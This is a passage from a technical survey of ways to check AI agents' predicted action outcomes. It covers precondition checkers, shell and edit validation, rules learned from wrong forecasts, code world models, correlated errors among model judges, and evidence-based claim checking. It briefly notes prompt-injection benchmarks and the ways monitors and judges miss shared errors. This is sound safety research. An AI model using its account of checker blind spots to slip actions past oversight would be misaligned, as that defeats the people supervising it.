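If the action goes beyond what the user authorised, it is "forbidden". If it is authorised but some requirements are unmet, it is "waiting", and the agent can try to meet them. Otherwise, it is "ready". After a successful action, SecureGARD removes the facts the action invalidated and adds those it established or observed.

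VIRF's verifier passes a plan when it can't derive a hazard, but SecureGARD holds back an action until it can confirm every listed requirement. Suppose an airline's agent may cancel a booking only if the customer hasn't flown any part of it. If the agent hasn't looked this up, SecureGARD would mark the cancellation "waiting". A missing fact therefore delays the action instead of letting a problem go undetected, provided that someone has listed the requirement.

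*Soteria* (2026) applies a rule like this to a whole plan before the agent starts. The plan is a short program with branches for different situations, and the rule requires a check for flown segments before any cancellation. In one example, a plan looks up the reservation, checks the customer's cabin class and insurance, and then cancels. Soteria rejects it because no path through the program includes the required check. Soteria can do this without data on whether the customer has flown, because the rule only requires that the agent check before cancelling.

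Xiong and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded against SecureGARD in three benchmarks where emails, web pages or tool outputs contained malicious instructions. These tests mainly measure whether an agent stays within its user's request. One of SecureGARD's built-in axioms forbids changes that don't follow from that request, and it may account for much of the result. The benchmarks don't show how often the requirements would catch an agent's own mistakes about what an action will do.

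### Exact and approximate checks on shell commands

A computer can directly supply some of the facts needed for a check. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this with shell commands, the typed instructions that agents often use to operate a computer. The check determines whether the command's syntax is valid, whether the program is installed, and whether the program's documentation lists the options used. A typical check takes about 2.5 milliseconds once the computer has stored the program's list of options.

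The test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One fifth were valid examples from a public collection. The others contained a deliberate error: bad syntax, a nonexistent program, or an invalid long or short option. The check caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones.

The first two questions have exact answers. The shell's parser decides whether the syntax is valid, and the system can look up whether a program is installed. These checks caught all the errors they were meant to catch, which made up half of the invalid commands, and raised no false alarms. They can still make mistakes in practice, since the lookup misses user-defined shortcuts and the parser rejects unfinished commands.

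The check on options is less reliable because it depends on a list extracted from help pages and manuals. It caught 91.6 per cent of the invalid options, but it also caused all 198 false alarms, each time because the list was missing an option that the program accepts. For example, the search program grep accepts both "--colour" and the American spelling, so a list with only one of them would make the check reject a command that works.

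The 91.6 per cent figure is also weak evidence of how well the check would catch invalid options in real use. Althoubi created the invalid options by choosing ones that were missing from the same kind of documentation that the check uses. The check was therefore almost certain to catch them whenever it had a list of a program's options, which it did for 91.1 per cent of the programs.

Some options consist of one dash and several letters, which may be a single option or several short ones run together. When the check skipped these, false alarms fell from 10.0 to 7.0 per cent and it caught just as many errors. However, none of the deliberate errors had this form, so the test couldn't show whether skipping such options would let errors through. Althoubi suggests blocking commands that fail an exact check but only warning the agent about unfamiliar options.

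The test doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes. Four fifths of its commands were invalid, but all 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. If real errors are that rare, most warnings could be false alarms. The check also covers only part of the agent's forecast. It can confirm that a command is valid, but a valid command may still delete the wrong files.

### Edits placed by line number or by content

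How an agent describes its action also affects whether a check can catch an error. An agent editing a program might ask to replace lines 40 to 52, assuming that they still contain the code it read earlier. If someone has since added a line near the top of the file, the edit will overwrite the wrong code without raising an error. If the agent instead quotes the code it wants to replace, it makes its belief about the file explicit. The computer can then check the quotation against the current file, which serves as the store of facts.

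Althoubi tested both approaches with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi set the correct result of each edit in advance, then made small changes to the files, such as changing the indentation or adding lines above the target. The table shows what happened to the edits after these changes. In the remaining cases, the edit failed with an error that the agent could respond to.

| How the edit finds its place | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly with no error |
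|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximately matching text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

After a shift of one line, line-number edits corrupted 99.1 per cent of the files. Exact quotation never caused a silent failure, but it often blocked correct edits because a change in indentation prevented a match. Even in unchanged files, 12.7 per cent of edits that replaced a whole function by name replaced the wrong function, because two functions had the same name.

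Quoting the text isn't enough if the editing program accepts doubtful matches. When the program used the first match, even if there were several, exact quotation failed silently in 2.0 per cent of cases. Approximate matching was much riskier for edits that changed several places at once, and 39 per cent of these failed silently because each quotation was shorter.

To reduce these failures, Althoubi built an editing tool that accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90 per cent similar to the quoted text and clearly better than the next-best match. The tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials. It applied 51 per cent of single edits to changed files, compared with 98 per cent for ordinary approximate matching, so the agent would have to retry or repair many more edits.

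## Rules learned from the agent's own wrong predictions

Hand-written rules cover only the mistakes that someone expected. Rules can also come from an agent's own history, because a wrong prediction points to something the agent didn't know. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns wrong predictions into rules and uses those rules to correct later predictions.

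They tested it mainly in Mars, a Minecraft-style survival game where the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. Mars can change the usual rules, so that eating a cow harms the player or building a table takes diamonds. A language model that relies on general knowledge will then make wrong predictions.

### How WALL-E 2.0 learns a rule

The system uses a language model, GPT-4 in the Mars tests, both to choose actions and to forecast their results. Zhou and colleagues limited the forecast to whether an action will succeed or fail, because the rest of the next state usually follows from that outcome. For example, if the player makes a table, there is one more table and less material. A full forecast would also have to include the weather and passing creatures.

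Learning has four stages:

1. A program compares the forecasts with what happened in the game and collects the wrong ones.
2. The language model reads the record of recent actions and proposes general rules about when an action fails, such as "making a tool fails if no table is nearby". It also builds a knowledge graph with links such as "a wooden sword requires a table" and "a table consumes two pieces of wood". A separate graph records where the agent has seen objects.
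3. The language model turns this knowledge into short Python functions. Each takes a state and an action and returns success or failure, with an explanation and a suggestion.
4. A program discards any rule that gave a wrong answer about a recorded action. From the rest, it keeps a small set that corrects as many of the wrong forecasts as possible.

Before each new action, the language model predicts the outcome and the rules run on the same state. If a rule contradicts the model's prediction, the rule's answer replaces it. If the final prediction is failure, the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, for instance that mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and proposes another action. After a fixed number of attempts, the published algorithm returns the latest proposal even if the rules still predict failure.

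This method mainly catches missed preconditions. It learns nothing from a silent failure, because the system counts the action as a success. The system also can't learn a rule until an action has failed. A failure does little harm in a game, but a household robot could ruin an oven.

### Choosing which rules to keep

A rule covers a wrong forecast if it applies to that case and gives the right answer. Let C be the set of candidate rules, cov(r) the wrong forecasts that rule r covers, and l the largest number of rules allowed. The system looks for the set

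R* = arg max |⋃ cov(r) for r in R|, over all R ⊆ C with |R| ≤ l.

This is a maximum-coverage problem. An earlier version of the system, *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), also subtracted a small penalty for each rule it kept. Both versions use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the rule covering the most remaining wrong forecasts and stops when no rule adds anything or the set is full.

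Suppose the language model wrongly expected six actions to succeed. In cases 1 and 2, the player tried to make a tool with no table nearby. In cases 3 and 4, the player lacked the materials. In case 5, the player tried to mine iron without a stone pickaxe, and in case 6, the player tried to mine a plant. The table's last three columns give the number of new cases each rule would cover at each pick.

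| Candidate rule | Cases covered | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Making a tool fails with no table nearby | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Making a tool fails without the materials | 3, 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C. Making a tool fails without a table or the materials | 1, 2, 3, 4 | **4** | – | – |
| D. Mining iron fails without a stone pickaxe or better | 5 | 1 | **1** | – |
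| E. Mining a plant fails | 6 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The method picks C, then D (which ties with E), then E. It drops A and B because C already covers their cases.

Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set of rules. If three rules cover cases {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}, and only two can be kept, it picks the rule with the most cases first and ends up covering five, although the two smaller rules together cover all six. But it always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as many cases as the best set of the same size.

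### Results in Mars

Over five learning episodes, the share of wrong forecasts that the rules corrected rose from 0 to 92.3 per cent. The agent's average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. Each achievement, such as making a new tool, earns one point, and changes in health add or subtract a tenth of a point. DreamerV3, which learns a neural world model by reinforcement learning, averaged 7.9 but trained for a million steps in each world, compared with 5,600 for WALL-E 2.0.

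Results vary widely between worlds, which the average does not show. The table compares WALL-E 2.0 with IfR, an earlier method that learns rules but keeps them in ordinary language.

| What Mars changed | IfR's reward | WALL-E 2.0's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Terrain | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Survival (food and creatures) | 7.7 | 13.8 |
| Tasks (materials and recipes) | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.8 | 5.5 |
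| Terrain and tasks | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Survival and tasks | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| All three | 0.1 | 1.3 |

WALL-E 2.0 did better whenever Mars changed only one kind of mechanic, but it had no advantage in any world with two changes. About three quarters of its overall lead comes from the survival world. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules suit specific mechanics and can't fully express more general ones. They ran only nine trials per world, and rewards varied widely between trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

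Random outcomes are another difficulty. In Mars, gathering materials at night often fails because of hostile creatures, but sometimes works. The system usually treats such actions as certain to fail, so its rules can forbid an action worth trying.

### Correct forecasts that rules overturn

The 92.3 per cent figure covers only forecasts that the language model got wrong. A rule that always contradicted the language model would score 100 per cent on this measure but would also make every correct forecast wrong. Neither WALL-E paper reports how often the rules overturned correct forecasts.

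Without that number, it isn't possible to tell how accurate the combined forecasts were. Let a be the share of forecasts that the language model gets right, c the share of its wrong forecasts that the rules correct, and w the share of its correct forecasts that they overturn. Then

accuracy with rules = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose the language model is right 80 per cent of the time and the rules correct 92.3 per cent of its wrong forecasts (c = 0.923). If the rules also overturn 5 per cent of its correct forecasts (w = 0.05), accuracy rises to about 94 per cent. If they overturn 23 per cent, accuracy does not improve. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the rules stop helping once w reaches about 5 per cent, so a more accurate model needs rules that overturn fewer of its correct forecasts.

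Discarding rules that gave wrong answers partly protects the agent, but only in situations it has already met. When Zhou and colleagues skipped the whole pruning stage, the reward fell to 1.5, below the 3.6 that the agent earned with no rules. They attribute the drop to noisy and conflicting rules. This suggests that unfiltered rules overturned many correct forecasts, though Zhou and colleagues didn't count them.

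One of the published rules could easily raise a false alarm. It predicts that placing a table will fail if the player can already see one, and suggests using the existing table. In the original wording, the player "should not" place a second table. The language model turned this advice about saving materials into a prediction of failure when it wrote the code.

### World models written as programs

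Other systems have a language model write the whole world model as a program, which can then compute the next state by itself. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can inspect, rerun and test such a program separately from the model that wrote it. Some of these programs are written in Python, while others list preconditions and effects in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

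Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, combined hundreds of small programs to model two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. One program might state that the player dies after touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" moves the player left at a certain speed. Each program i gives a probability pᵢ for the next observation and has a weight θᵢ, and the system multiplies them:

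p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

A program with a weight of zero has no effect. The system fits the weights to recorded play, removes programs with low weights, and repeats the process as it collects more data.

For Montezuma's Revenge, the system started from a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames. On 1,000 random frames that it hadn't trained on, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one large program. It correctly predicted 76 per cent of the attributes of moving objects, such as their speed, down from 93 per cent on the training recording. WorldCoder's program let the player fly around the map and included bullets that don't exist in the game.

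Adding constraints that ruled out physically impossible scenes raised the accuracy for whole observations only from 30 to 31 per cent, but the agent then reached its goal in five of nine attempts, up from two. Nine attempts is a small sample, but the result suggests that average accuracy can fail to reflect the errors that matter most for planning.

In later systems such as *Memento 3* (2026) and *OPINE-World* (2026), the agent compares each prediction with what it observes as it works, and revises its program when they differ. *CASSANDRA* (2026) warns that a revision based on a wrong idea may fix one prediction but make others worse. The errors it looks for include overly restrictive preconditions, which would cause false alarms in a check.

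Programs written by a language model predict much better when the model can read the environment's rules. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a program written from the rules was right in every case of a test designed to cover each part of them. A neural network trained on 10,000 recorded transitions was right in 50 per cent of cases. A simple program that looked up the most similar recorded transition was right in 30 per cent, yet it exactly reproduced all eight complete runs of ordinary play. A world model can therefore predict familiar situations perfectly without containing the rules.

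Written rules don't guarantee a faithful model either. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 game descriptions written by language models, all of which ran and passed basic validity checks. Only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. The language models added structure more often than they left it out, and common differences included extra states and transitions.

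### Rules that random testing misses

A program can pass every test and still lack an important rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this with a small chess-like game. If neither side has won after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides 2.5 per cent of games between players who move at random, but about half of games between competent players.

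GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for the game from a description that omitted the rule, together with about 40 random games. A program passed if it reproduced every recorded transition. If a rule affects a fraction r of random games, the chance that N games never show it is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, this is about 36 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent would take 180 random games.

Nine of the 20 programs passed, each because none of its sample games had ended under the missing rule. A planner that used these programs scored 34.5 per cent against an opponent with the correct rules, counting a draw as half a win. Equal players would score about 50 per cent. When Aguilar Martín included the rule in the description, all 20 programs passed and the score rose to 47.1 per cent.

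Giving the language models more examples didn't help them work out the missing rule, even when the examples were chosen to show it. WALL-E 2.0 did learn rules from examples, but they were simpler. Most link an immediate failure to one visible condition, such as a missing tool.

### Whether the store repeats the agent's mistakes

Rules written by a language model may contain the same mistakes as the agent they are supposed to check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with more answers per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came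 from different companies.

These shared errors also affect models that judge other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy.

For leading models from different companies, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.42 when they judged pairs of answers. Suppose an agent and a store each make wrong success-or-failure forecasts at rate e, and their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both are wrong about the same action is

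e² + ρe(1 − e).

If the agent and the store are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time, so the store misses a tenth of the agent's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong 4.8 per cent of the time, and the store misses nearly half of the agent's errors. This is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured forecasts of what actions will do.

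Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, so together they were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Mixing strong and weak models can help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8, though more independent evidence didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

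Programs written by different models also share failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Different models wrote more varied programs than a single model did, but these still failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) counted 429 coincident failures among 48 programs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many came from a few weaknesses in the specification that all the programs followed. A majority vote among the programs still reduced failures significantly.

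### What real outcomes and human review add

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write both a program describing the environment and the requirements the program should meet. A formal verifier would look for conflicts between them, and the model would revise its work in response. If the model made the same wrong assumption in both, the verifier would find no conflict. But the agent would also act in the environment and collect new observations, which could expose the mistake.

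In the WALL-E experiments, rules learned from real outcomes helped much more than the language model's own forecasts. When GPT-4 checked proposed actions in Mars using only its own forecasts, the reward rose from 3.6 to just 3.8. With learned rules, it reached 6.7. The earlier system had similar results in Minecraft, where the success rate was 37 per cent without a world model, 38 per cent with the language model's own forecasts and 69 per cent with learned rules. The same language model wrote the rules, but the game's responses gave it facts it lacked.

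Some of the code reintroduces the language model's errors. One WALL-E 2.0 function checks whether the player has enough materials to make a tool, but it gets the list of required materials from the language model. In a world with changed recipes, the model may well return the usual recipe and repeat the mistake the rule was meant to correct. The function would be safer if it took the recipe from the knowledge graph, as another learned rule does.

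Real outcomes also correct an agent's predictions only about what it has tried, and shields built from sampled data have the same limit. Choosing tests better can help more than adding random ones. Aguilar Martín built a second game in which a faulty model passed a test of 2,000 random games but lost every game against a competent opponent. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

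People can supply facts that neither the language model nor the recorded outcomes contain. VIRF's experts corrected a model's draft axioms, and in Aguilar Martín's chess-like game, adding the missing rule to the description removed most of the disadvantage. But a reviewer who reads only the finished rules can easily overlook a missing one. Comparing the rules with the original instructions, or with a list of cases the agent has never tried, makes gaps easier to find.

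## Checking predictions against retrieved documents and graph facts

A system can search a manual or a knowledge graph when the agent is about to act and retrieve the parts that apply, so developers don't have to turn the source into rules in advance. The system can give this evidence to the model that makes the forecast, or use it to test a forecast the model has already made. Giving the model evidence may improve its forecasts, but only testing the finished forecast provides an outside check.

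*MedRule-KG* (2025) describes two ways to use the same facts when predicting whether two drugs are unsafe together. In one version, the language model's prompt includes the facts that drug A blocks the enzyme CYP3A4 and that this enzyme breaks down drug B, so B could build up in the body. The model can still misread these facts and give the wrong answer. In another version, a program applies three rules to the facts after the model has answered and replaces any answer that breaks a rule. The final answer then always agrees with the rules, although the rules or the facts may be wrong.

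### How R-WoM uses tutorials

R-WoM, the system that Mei and colleagues built, gives evidence to the model that makes the forecast. Its store holds more than 30,000 passages from WikiHow and from the documentation of programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GitLab. It works in four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the user's request as a search query. For example, "Fork ChatGPT" becomes a question about how to fork, or copy, the ChatGPT repository in GitLab.
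2. A search program finds the passages closest in meaning to the query. A language model reranks them by how well they fit the task, and R-WoM keeps the top five.
3. The agent proposes several actions. For each one, the model reads the tutorials and predicts the next few states of the screen.
4. The model ranks the predicted outcomes against each other, again with the tutorials in view, and the agent carries out the best action.

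The same language model proposes the actions, predicts their results and ranks them. The tutorials can fill gaps in its knowledge of a program, but no separate procedure checks its finished predictions against the tutorials.

### What tutorials and predictions contribute

In Mei and colleagues' test of whole procedures, tutorials raised the three models' scores from 50–65 per cent to 85–95 per cent. But annotators had picked a relevant passage for each of the 40 tasks, and the judge compared the procedures with those passages. The test therefore partly measured whether models could follow instructions they had just read, and it left out tasks that no tutorial covers.

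In later experiments, search with rewriting and reranking put the right passage in the top five results for more than 85 per cent of tasks on one benchmark and more than 90 per cent on another. Mei and colleagues then tested complete agents on desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and website tasks from the WebArena benchmark. The largest relative gains over the next-best method were 23.4 per cent on OSWorld, where success rose from 31.2 to 38.5 per cent, and 16.3 per cent on WebArena, where it rose from 24.5 to 28.5 per cent. These results cover only the 87 OSWorld tasks and 113 WebArena tasks that had tutorials. Success rose further when people picked the tutorials.

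Tutorials also seemed to make longer forecasts more useful. WebDreamer, an earlier system that doesn't use tutorials, stopped improving when it predicted more than two steps ahead. R-WoM improved up to three steps and then got worse.

These experiments didn't include an agent that had tutorials and a judge but no predictions. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, using 360 OSWorld tasks with a tutorial for each. In the versions with a judge, the model proposed three actions at each step and then chose among them. In some of these versions, it also saw written predictions of each action's outcome. In others, it saw real screenshots of what followed, which the researchers obtained by running each action and then resetting the computer.

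| What the agent had | Success, Qwen3-VL-32B | Success, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorial or judge | 44.9% | 65.7% |
| Judge | 47.4% | 65.1% |
| Tutorial | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| Tutorial and judge | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Tutorial, judge and written predictions | 51.5–54.0% | 70.2–71.7% |
| Tutorial, judge and real future screenshots | 57.5–58.0% | 70.1–72.3% |

The ranges cover forecasts of one, two and three steps. Once the agent had a tutorial and a judge, written predictions did not clearly help, and the older model's success rate fell. Some of the predictions were wrong or too vague to be useful. But even real screenshots of future screens added very little, so the quality of the predictions wasn't the main problem. Without tutorials, seeing the real screen two steps ahead raised the older model's success rate from 47.4 to 50.6 per cent, which suggests that tutorials supplied some of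 the same information.

Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen real future screenshots. Most often, the agent had misjudged whether the task was complete, for instance by stopping too early. Accurate evidence about an outcome doesn't help if the model can't tell whether the outcome meets the goal. The judges were all Qwen models with no special training for judging, so other models might make better use of the screenshots.

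### Checking a finished forecast claim by claim

To test a finished forecast, a system splits it into atomic claims, each containing a single assertion. For each claim, it retrieves relevant passages or looks for a path of links in a graph, then labels the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with breast cancer and tuberculosis who takes the cancer drug abemaciclib and the antibiotic rifampin. Suppose an AI agent had proposed adding the rifampin and predicted that it would cure her tuberculosis without weakening the cancer treatment. A check might split that prediction as follows.

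| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rifampin is a treatment for tuberculosis | The drug's documentation lists this use | Supported |
| Abemaciclib will work as well as before | Rifampin increases the enzyme CYP3A4, which breaks down abemaciclib | Contradicted |
| Her strain of tuberculosis responds to rifampin | Some strains are resistant, and her record has no test result | Not found |

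The contradiction appears only when two facts are combined. A passage about rifampin might mention the enzyme but not abemaciclib, whereas a graph can connect the two drugs through the enzyme.

Under the fact-checking instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one contradicted claim is enough to reject the whole forecast, and the label "supported" is allowed only if the evidence covers every important part. So even if the doctor dealt with the drug interaction, the forecast would still lack support until someone tested the strain.

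A checker can easily confuse "not found" with "contradicted". *LLMpedia* (2026) warns that a language model acting as a judge will treat missing evidence as evidence against a claim unless its instructions explicitly forbid this. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) separates claims that the evidence doesn't settle from claims that the graph can't express. If a graph has no link type for drug resistance, for example, searching it again won't settle a claim about drug resistance. *ClaimPKG* (2025) defines only two labels, "supported" and "refuted", so it has to give one of them even to claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

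### Results for prescriptions, code and medical answers

Most tests of this method use medical text or program code, and few use agents' forecasts. Prescriptions are fairly close to such forecasts, since each depends on predicting what the drugs will do to a patient. Zhu and colleagues built PharmGraph-Auditor, which divides a prescription review into questions about matters such as doses and interactions. A database holds numerical limits, and a graph links drugs to their ingredients and interactions. For each question, a program retrieves the relevant facts, and a language model writes the report. If the patient's record lacks something the check needs, such as a kidney test, the report lists the gap.

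The researchers tested the system on 100 sets of hospital records and prescriptions, with five questions about each. A senior pharmacist had identified 37 problems. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Reviewer | Problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist working from memory | 17 of 37 | 0 |
| Hospital's older rule-based system | 25 of 37 | 23 |
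| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 of 37 | 9 |

The pharmacist had found the 37 problems with the help of facts from PharmGraph-Auditor's own store. If the store lacked a fact, the system and the pharmacist may both have missed the same problem, and the test wouldn't have counted it. The system's true detection rate may therefore be below 70 per cent.

A significant share of the false alarms about whether a drug suited the patient's condition arose because the system didn't account for hospital routines. For example, hospitals routinely use saline to dissolve drugs and flush tubes, but saline's documentation doesn't list these as medical uses, so the language model reported a mismatch. In effect, it labelled a use "contradicted" when the correct label was "not found".

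Another experiment used more than 1,000 artificial prescriptions to compare ways of giving evidence to the reviewing model. Without documents, the model found 52 per cent of the errors, and 39 per cent of its alarms were correct. With each drug's full package insert in the prompt, these figures rose to 76 and 58 per cent. When the system retrieved only the facts for each question, the figures were 95 and 79 per cent. The model that wrote the test cases based every error on a package insert, so the documents always covered the problem. This may partly explain why detection was so much better than with real prescriptions.

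Some claims about software can be checked exactly. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) had two language models update 51 pieces of Android code that used outdated functions. Their checker took the functions and constants from the new code and looked them up in a table built from the official documentation. One update used a constant called CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM, which doesn't exist. All the checker's alarms were correct, and it caught 73 per cent of the updates with invented names from one model and 90 per cent from the other. When GPT-5-mini did the checking instead, it caught 56 to 67 per cent, and a third to a half of its alarms were false.

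The closed-world assumption is reasonable here because the documentation is meant to list every public function, so the checker can treat a missing name as an error. But it can't check whether a real function will do what the programmer wants. Of one model's 36 faulty updates, 15 contained no invented names and were wrong for other reasons.

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) checks claims in medical answers by combining a model that compares them with retrieved passages and a separate score from a medical graph. One claim was that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, which is false because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness. The retrieved passages didn't mention the syndrome, and the text model gave the claim a 0.93 probability of being supported, but its score from the graph was only 0.05.

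MedRAGChecker combines the text probability p and the graph score s into a final score P:

logit(P) = β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

For the aspirin claim, P was 0.18, so the system correctly rejected it. This implies a β of about 0.26, which gives the graph roughly three quarters of the weight. The system uses this formula only when p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, and otherwise relies on the text alone. This limits errors from an incomplete graph, which can make true claims look false.

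People agreed with the combined verdicts 69.8 per cent of the time and with the text-only verdicts 63.4 per cent. The paper says the two versions gave opposite verdicts on these claims, but if so, the figures should add up to 100. The text model's labels matched those of GPT-4.1 for 87.4 per cent of claims, but it was poor at finding contradictions, with an F1 score of only 0.41 for them.

Graph paths alone are a similarly rough guide to whether a claim is correct. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, which finds the shortest path in the graph between a claim's two medical terms. The path's score depends partly on its length and on how closely its links match the relation in the claim. Clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer in a set. FAITH identified 59 per cent of these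 claims, and 65 per cent of the claims it picked out were ones the clinicians had marked. It skips any claim whose terms it can't match to the graph, so an answer can score well without being fully checked.

### Why effects are harder to verify than standing facts

An action's effect depends on the state in which the agent acts, whereas facts such as a drug's ingredients or a function's name stay the same across situations. For example, rifampin weakens the cancer treatment only if the patient is taking a drug such as abemaciclib. The documentation can supply this general rule, but checking the prediction also requires current facts about the patient.

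Those facts may be hard to retrieve even when someone has recorded them. In the hospital test, the older system found none of the problems involving special groups, such as patients with poor kidney function, while PharmGraph-Auditor found most of them. Zhu and colleagues explain that the relevant information was often in written notes and laboratory reports, which the older system's rules couldn't read.

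Documents also tend to describe how a procedure works when someone follows it correctly. In one of Mei and colleagues' examples, a user wants to save a web page as a PDF, and R-WoM retrieves instructions to open Chrome's print menu, select "Save as PDF" and click "Print". Suppose the agent predicts that this will create a PDF and change nothing else. The instructions support the first part of the prediction. But if the folder already contains a file with the same name, the agent might overwrite it, and the instructions don't cover that case. The check should label the second part "not found".

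A plan can also match a tutorial word for word and still fail because the agent starts from the wrong screen or has the wrong file open. A check can catch this mistake only if it also compares the tutorial's starting conditions with the current state.

Mei and colleagues' judge rejected steps in a procedure that conflicted with the tutorial but accepted extra steps that the tutorial didn't cover. This is reasonable for measuring whether a procedure fits the software, since a tutorial rarely covers a whole task. As a safety check, though, the same rule would accept a harmful step that no tutorial mentions.

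### Outdated, irrelevant and conflicting evidence

A search can return a relevant passage that describes the wrong version of a program. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about the stability of a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. An ordinary search also returns passages about versions 14 and 16, and the documentation for version 16.20.2 lists the function as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. A model that reads all of these may give the wrong answer.

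Searching by similarity doesn't solve this problem, because old and new versions of a document use nearly the same words. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that if a policy's time limit changes from 30 to 60 days, both versions match a question about the limit almost equally well. It reports that VersionRAG, which tracks document versions, answered 90 per cent of version-related questions correctly, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary retrieval. A check on a software agent would also need to identify the installed software version, which the computer can usually report.

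Retrieving the current documentation doesn't ensure that a model will use it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) warns that models don't always follow correct documentation, particularly when it may conflict with what they learned in training. This is another reason to check the finished forecast against the evidence in a separate step, using an ordinary program where possible.

Irrelevant passages often share words with the request. When a user asked R-WoM to calculate employees' ages from their birthdays, it retrieved instructions for changing the format of dates. Retrieval failed on four or five OSWorld tasks and 16 or 17 WebArena tasks, depending on the model. The agents still completed more than half of these tasks, and WebDreamer also failed the rest. Mei and colleagues suggest that R-WoM could still complete tasks because the model was instructed to ignore tutorials that didn't match the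 screen.

A check needs a similar safeguard, because an irrelevant passage can look like support. In the aspirin example, the text model was confident even though the passages didn't mention the main danger. If a passage doesn't address the claim, the label should be "not found", even if the wording is similar.

Sources can also contradict each other. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* includes a "conflicting" label for such cases. Some conflicts disappear once the check takes the situation into account. Each Node.js passage is correct for its own version, and two doses of a drug may be right for different patients. PharmGraph-Auditor looks for the dosage rule that best fits the patient's age and kidney function, and uses a more general rule only if it finds no exact match.

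If the conflict remains, the check could favor more authoritative sources, as VIRF's developers did when they wrote its axioms. Counting how many passages support each side is less reliable, because several pages may have copied the same mistake. When the sources are equally authoritative, the check should give no verdict and show the conflicting passages to the person who has to decide.

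## Shields computed from a model of the environment

A shield is a component that removes or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. A program computes it from a model of the environment and a safety requirement, working out which later states the agent could still avoid. This calculation is needed because some mistakes become irreversible before anything bad has happened. A driver who brakes too late, for example, is still on the road when it becomes too late to stop in time. A manual that describes only an action's immediate result may not reveal such a mistake. Engineers first proposed shields for conventional control systems. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error.

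### How a program computes a shield

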